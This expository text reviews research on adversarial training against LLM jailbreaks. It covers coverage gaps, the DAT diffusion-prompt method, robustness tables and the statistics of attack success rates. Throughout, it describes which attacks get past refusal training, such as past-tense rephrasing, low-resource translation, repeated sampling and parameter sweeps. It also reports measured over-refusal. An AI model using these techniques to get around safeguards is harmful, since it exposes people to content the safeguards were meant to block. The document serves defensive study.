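Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain such failures by separating two sources of error. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over all the prompts that people might write, and $R_{\text{emp}}$ the same average over the $n$ prompts in the training set. A real search finds only some damaging perturbation of each prompt, so the loss that training actually sees, $\hat R$, is lower than $R_{\text{emp}}$. The gap between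 the loss in training and the loss in the world is then

$$R_{\text{pop}}-\hat R \;=\; \underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{poor coverage}} \;+\; \underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}}-\hat R)}_{\text{poor search}}.$$

Suppose training ends with a loss of 0.2, a perfect search around the same prompts would find a loss of 0.3, and the average over all prompts is 0.9. A better search can close only 0.1 of the 0.7 gap. The other 0.6 comes from prompts unlike those in the training set. Hu and colleagues argue that work on language models has concentrated on the search and neglected the coverage of the training prompts.

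CAT can fail when a question is rephrased in the past tense, because the rephrased question lies outside the small region around each prompt that CAT searches. It has different words and usually a different number of tokens.

Hu and colleagues give translation as a second example, but the evidence for it is weaker. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusal training tends to carry over to other languages. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into Zulu, Hmong, Guarani and Scots Gaelic and tried them on three open models. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7% when a judge assessed the content. Vicuna, one of the three models, merely translated the request back into English in 31 of its 50 final answers.

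A limit on each prompt in a fixed list has the same coverage gap. Boero and colleagues point out that enforcing a limit only at sampled points amounts to dropping it everywhere else. If a kind of request makes up a share $s$ of the distribution, a random list of $N$ prompts misses it with probability $(1-s)^N$. Hounie and colleagues used about 12,000 harmful prompts, and a random list of that size has a 30% chance of missing a kind of request that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. If the source of the list contains no past-tense requests, a longer list from the same source will not help. Hounie and colleagues leave open how quickly the solution on a finite sample approaches the one for the whole distribution.

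A developer who knows which kinds of prompts are missing from the training data can add them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and past-tense requests paired with refusals, then tested it on 50 other requests. They also measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
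|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples closed this gap, though at 5% the model already refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Nobody can list all the gaps in advance, which is a harder problem.

### Generating the missing prompts

Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), produces varied prompts automatically. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a sequence, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. If the answer is fixed and the prompt is blank, the diffusion model fills in prompts that could plausibly have led to that answer. DAT works as follows:

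1. Take a compliant answer to each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench's training set.
2. Have LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, write 1,000 prompts for each answer.
3. Try every prompt on the model that needs protection, score the replies with an automated judge called StrongREJECT, and keep the 16 most effective prompts for each request.
4. Train on these 1,600 prompts with CAT's embedding search, while a KL penalty keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations close to the original.

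The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]+\lambda\, L_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $y$ is a harmful answer, $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model's distribution over prompts, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is CAT's safety loss. DAT is still worst-case training because it keeps the maximum over perturbations, while the diffusion model widens the set of prompts in the average. Hu and colleagues removed CAT's limit on the size of a perturbation, so only the number of search steps restricts it.

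They expect the generated prompts to exploit weaknesses that many models share. A GCG suffix often relies on a quirk of one model, whereas a natural prompt that fits a harmful answer should work on models trained on similar text. In their tests, generated prompts that broke Llama 3 8B also worked on five other models more often than GCG suffixes did.

### What the bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the error from using generated prompts in place of real ones. It has two assumptions. The worst-case loss must lie between $-M$ and $M$, and the generator's prompts must be close to the real ones in total variation. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no prompt in common. If the distance, averaged over harmful answers, is at most $\varepsilon$,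 then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\;\le\; 2M\varepsilon,$$

where $R_{\text{pop}}$ now covers only prompts that lead to harmful answers, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the average loss over the generator's prompts. The proof is short. For a fixed answer $y$, with $q$ as the real distribution and $\ell$ as the worst-case loss,

$$\Big|\sum_x \big(q(x\mid y)-p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)\big)\,\ell(x,y)\Big| \;\le\; M\sum_x \big|q(x\mid y)-p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)\big|.$$

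The last sum is twice the total variation distance. Averaging over answers gives the result.

With $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two averages differ by at most 1. With $\varepsilon=1$, the bound is 10, which any two averages of numbers between −5 and 5 already satisfy. The theorem is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small, and Hu and colleagues do not estimate $\varepsilon$. It could be large, because small differences in the probability of each token add up over a whole prompt.

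The training procedure also departs from the bound's assumptions. Hu and colleagues removed the cutoffs on CAT's safety losses because the models were more robust without them, so the loss is no longer bounded. They trained on the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000, which are not a random sample from the generator. The bound is a reason to want a realistic generator, but the case for DAT depends on its experiments.

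### Results against other defences

Hu and colleagues tested two models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public collection. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly altered copies of a request, and the "plain" attack samples 1,000 answers to the original request. The inpainting attack uses prompts from a diffusion model. "Any" is the share of requests on which at least one of the five attacks succeeded.

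The baselines include latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs a network's inner-layer activations instead of its embeddings, and circuit breakers, which SaP's testers also used as a baseline. The MixAT models are the versions trained on some GCG attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain | Inpainting | Any | XSTest answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
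| Llama 3 8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 | 63.6 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
| Generated prompts, no search | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |
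| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 | 78.9 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 | 78.7 |
| MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 | 77.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 | 77.3 |

For 36% of requests, at least one attack broke the DAT version of Llama, less than half the rate for the next best defence. The difference was larger on Qwen, at 18% against 75%. Chance cannot explain gaps this large on 100 requests.

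However, almost all of the advantage comes from the inpainting attack, which generates its prompts in the same way as DAT's training data. The other four attacks together could have broken between 8% and 18% of requests on the DAT version of Llama, depending on how much their successes overlapped, and between 4% and 10% on the MixAT version. On Qwen, the two methods would be about equal without the inpainting attack. The results show that DAT protects well against the kind of prompt it trains on, but they are weaker evidence that it closes other gaps in coverage. Hu and colleagues did not test past-tense or translated requests, the failures that motivated the method.

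Training on the generated prompts without a search gave nearly the opposite pattern to CAT. The inpainting attack succeeded 23% of the time, but Best-of-N succeeded 88% of the time and GCG 20%. Neither the variety of these prompts nor CAT's search made up for the lack of the other. This suggests that pointwise limits on a broad list of unaltered prompts would also leave a model vulnerable to altered ones, although the experiment used an average loss without limits.

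Llama was at least as helpful after DAT as after CAT, but both versions answered about 20 percentage points fewer of XSTest's prompts than the original model. Qwen answered more of these prompts after CAT than after DAT. Its score on ARC's easier science questions fell from 86.2% to 81.6% with DAT and hardly changed with CAT. The high XSTest score for circuit breakers is not comparable because that method's training data included XSTest.

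The amount and quality of the generated data both mattered. On Llama, raising the number of prompts per request from one to 16 lowered the inpainting attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues instead kept the 16 least effective prompts out of each 1,000, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, more often than with a single effective prompt.

Differences in tuning may account for some of DAT's advantage over CAT. According to the main text, the settings came from CAT, but the appendix lists different learning rates and batch sizes for the two methods on Llama, and twice as many search steps for DAT on Qwen. DAT also needs more preparation, since it generates and tests 100,000 prompts before training starts. Hu and colleagues don't report how long this takes.

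In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also blame narrow coverage, but they trace it to the answer the attacks aim for. They argue that searching for attacks that produce one fixed harmful answer yields attacks that are too similar. They report that after they removed the fixed answer, the attacks in training became more varied and the model more robust.

### How much a success rate can tell

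*MixAT* reports that its attacks, taken together, succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests, while Hu and colleagues measured 77% and 75% on the released MixAT models. Results can also differ for a single attack. PAIR succeeded against the CAT version of Llama 3 8B on 70% of requests in *MixAT* but on 13% in the table above. Hu and colleagues had trained their own CAT model for that test and set up PAIR differently.

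Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare an attack success rate to a survival rate in a clinical trial. Each observed rate estimates a broader quantity, and two estimates are comparable only if they measure the same thing in the same way.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the number of prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues, *MixAT* and WARDEN's developers all used 40 prompts, so a result of zero can still hide a true rate of about 7%. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in 40 independent tests is $(1-p)^{40}$. Setting this to 5% gives

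$$p = 1-0.05^{1/40}\approx 7.2\%.$$

If no attack succeeds on any of 100 test prompts, the upper limit on the success rate is 3% at one-sided 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1% at the same confidence, a developer needs 299 prompts without a single success.

For two-sided intervals, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) recommends the Wilson score interval because the usual normal approximation works badly near 0% and 100%. For zero successes in 40, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, while Wilson's runs from 0% to 8.8%. For five successes in 40 (12.5%), Wilson's interval runs from 5.5% to 26.1%.

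Comparing two defences on the same 40 prompts requires similar care. A standard sign test can find a difference at the 5% level only if their results differ on at least six prompts, and if they differ on exactly six, all six must favour the same defence. On Mistral, WARDEN reduced the number of prompts on which GCG succeeded from 13 to seven. This difference passes the test only if GCG succeeded on no prompt where it had previously failed. These calculations also assume that new prompts resemble the tested ones, so even a narrow interval does not apply to prompts rewritten in a different tense.

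The number of attempts can matter more than the number of prompts. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose that number because an earlier study sampled 392 answers per request for a new attack but only one for GCG, then reported that the new attack was better, by 89% to 31%. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 for 100 answers to each of 50 plainly worded harmful requests, and their stricter judge found at least one success for half of the requests.

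The 99.8% refusal rate that Hounie and colleagues reported for pointwise constraints doesn't show whether retrying would help an attacker, because it counts only one response per prompt. If each prompt had a 0.2% chance of getting an answer, 1,000 attempts at that prompt would produce at least one answer 86% of the time. If the model instead always answered one prompt in 500 and always refused the rest, retrying would gain nothing. CAT has been tested with retries, and 1,000 attempts at each plain request never succeeded against either of Hu and colleagues' CAT models.

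Attackers can also vary an attack's settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the best of 36 settings of one attack broke Mistral 7B on 81% of requests, about five times the rate of a typical setting. For every request, at least one of the settings worked.

### Errors by the judge

An automated judge makes two kinds of mistake. If it recognises a share $a$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $b$ of failures, a true success rate of $\alpha$ produces an expected ASR of

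$$a\,\alpha + b\,(1-\alpha).$$

For a robust model, the second term can dominate. With $\alpha=2\%$, $a=90\%$ and $b=5\%$, the expected ASR is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues also show that a comparison between two models can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model.

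The StrongREJECT judge, which Hu and colleagues used, seems to flag many harmless answers. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers to harmful requests, all of which StrongREJECT had marked as harmful answers. They judged only 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. Best-of-N benefited most from these errors because it collects thousands of answers, any of which the judge may wrongly mark as harmful.

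The paper also reports that four other judges did little better than chance. The sample they judged was difficult because it contained only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which left out the clear refusals that judges usually get right.

Hu and colleagues counted a request as broken after one flagged answer, so some of their rates are probably too high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not include adversarially trained models, so it is unknown whether the errors favour DAT.

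### Counting the attacker's computation

A success rate after ten attempts doesn't distinguish a model that complies on the first attempt from one that complies only on the tenth. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore measure how much computation an attack needs. They count arithmetic operations, estimating that a model with $N$ parameters uses about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens. They plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average number of operations used per request. One summary of this curve is the number of operations at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

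The evaluation used three sizes of Qwen2.5 and 200 HarmBench requests, with at most ten steps per attack. The template attack disguises the request using one of eight prewritten templates. Compute is given in trillions of operations.

| Parameters | GCG: cost of 50% risk | GCG: final ASR | Template: cost of 50% risk | Template: final ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
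| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the effort needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for the template attack. The attack success rate (ASR) was similar across sizes for the template attack but fell by 26 points for GCG, contrary to a caption in the paper that describes the ASR as similar.

These increases depend on more than resistance. A larger model takes more computation to run, so an attacker who needed no extra steps would still use up to 15 times as much computation for GCG. The totals also include a judge with 8 billion parameters. By the paper's formula, the judge accounts for more than 95% of the computation in each template attempt on the smallest model, and this fixed amount masks much of the rise in the attacker's own computation. All the amounts are small in absolute terms.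 At its rated speed, an A100 performs 400 trillion operations in little more than a second.

The method is more revealing when used to compare models of the same size. One version of Qwen3-4B has extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. That training raised the compute PAIR needed to reach 50% risk from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion operations and lowered PAIR's final ASR from 98% to 75%. But the ASR of GCG, which attacks with token suffixes, rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test CAT, DAT or any model trained with pointwise constraints.

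### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Attackers can strengthen an attack by adapting it to the defence as well as by using more computation. The adaptive attack on SaP removed almost all of its protection. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that attacks adapted to each defence had overcome most of 12 published defences. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite this result as evidence that weaker tests overstate robustness.

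GCG and PAIR adapt to a model's responses, but none of the attacks in Hu and colleagues' tests targeted weaknesses specific to DAT. Such an attack would search for prompts that the diffusion model rarely generates. For a model with a limit on every training prompt, the equivalent attack would search for wordings missing from the training list.
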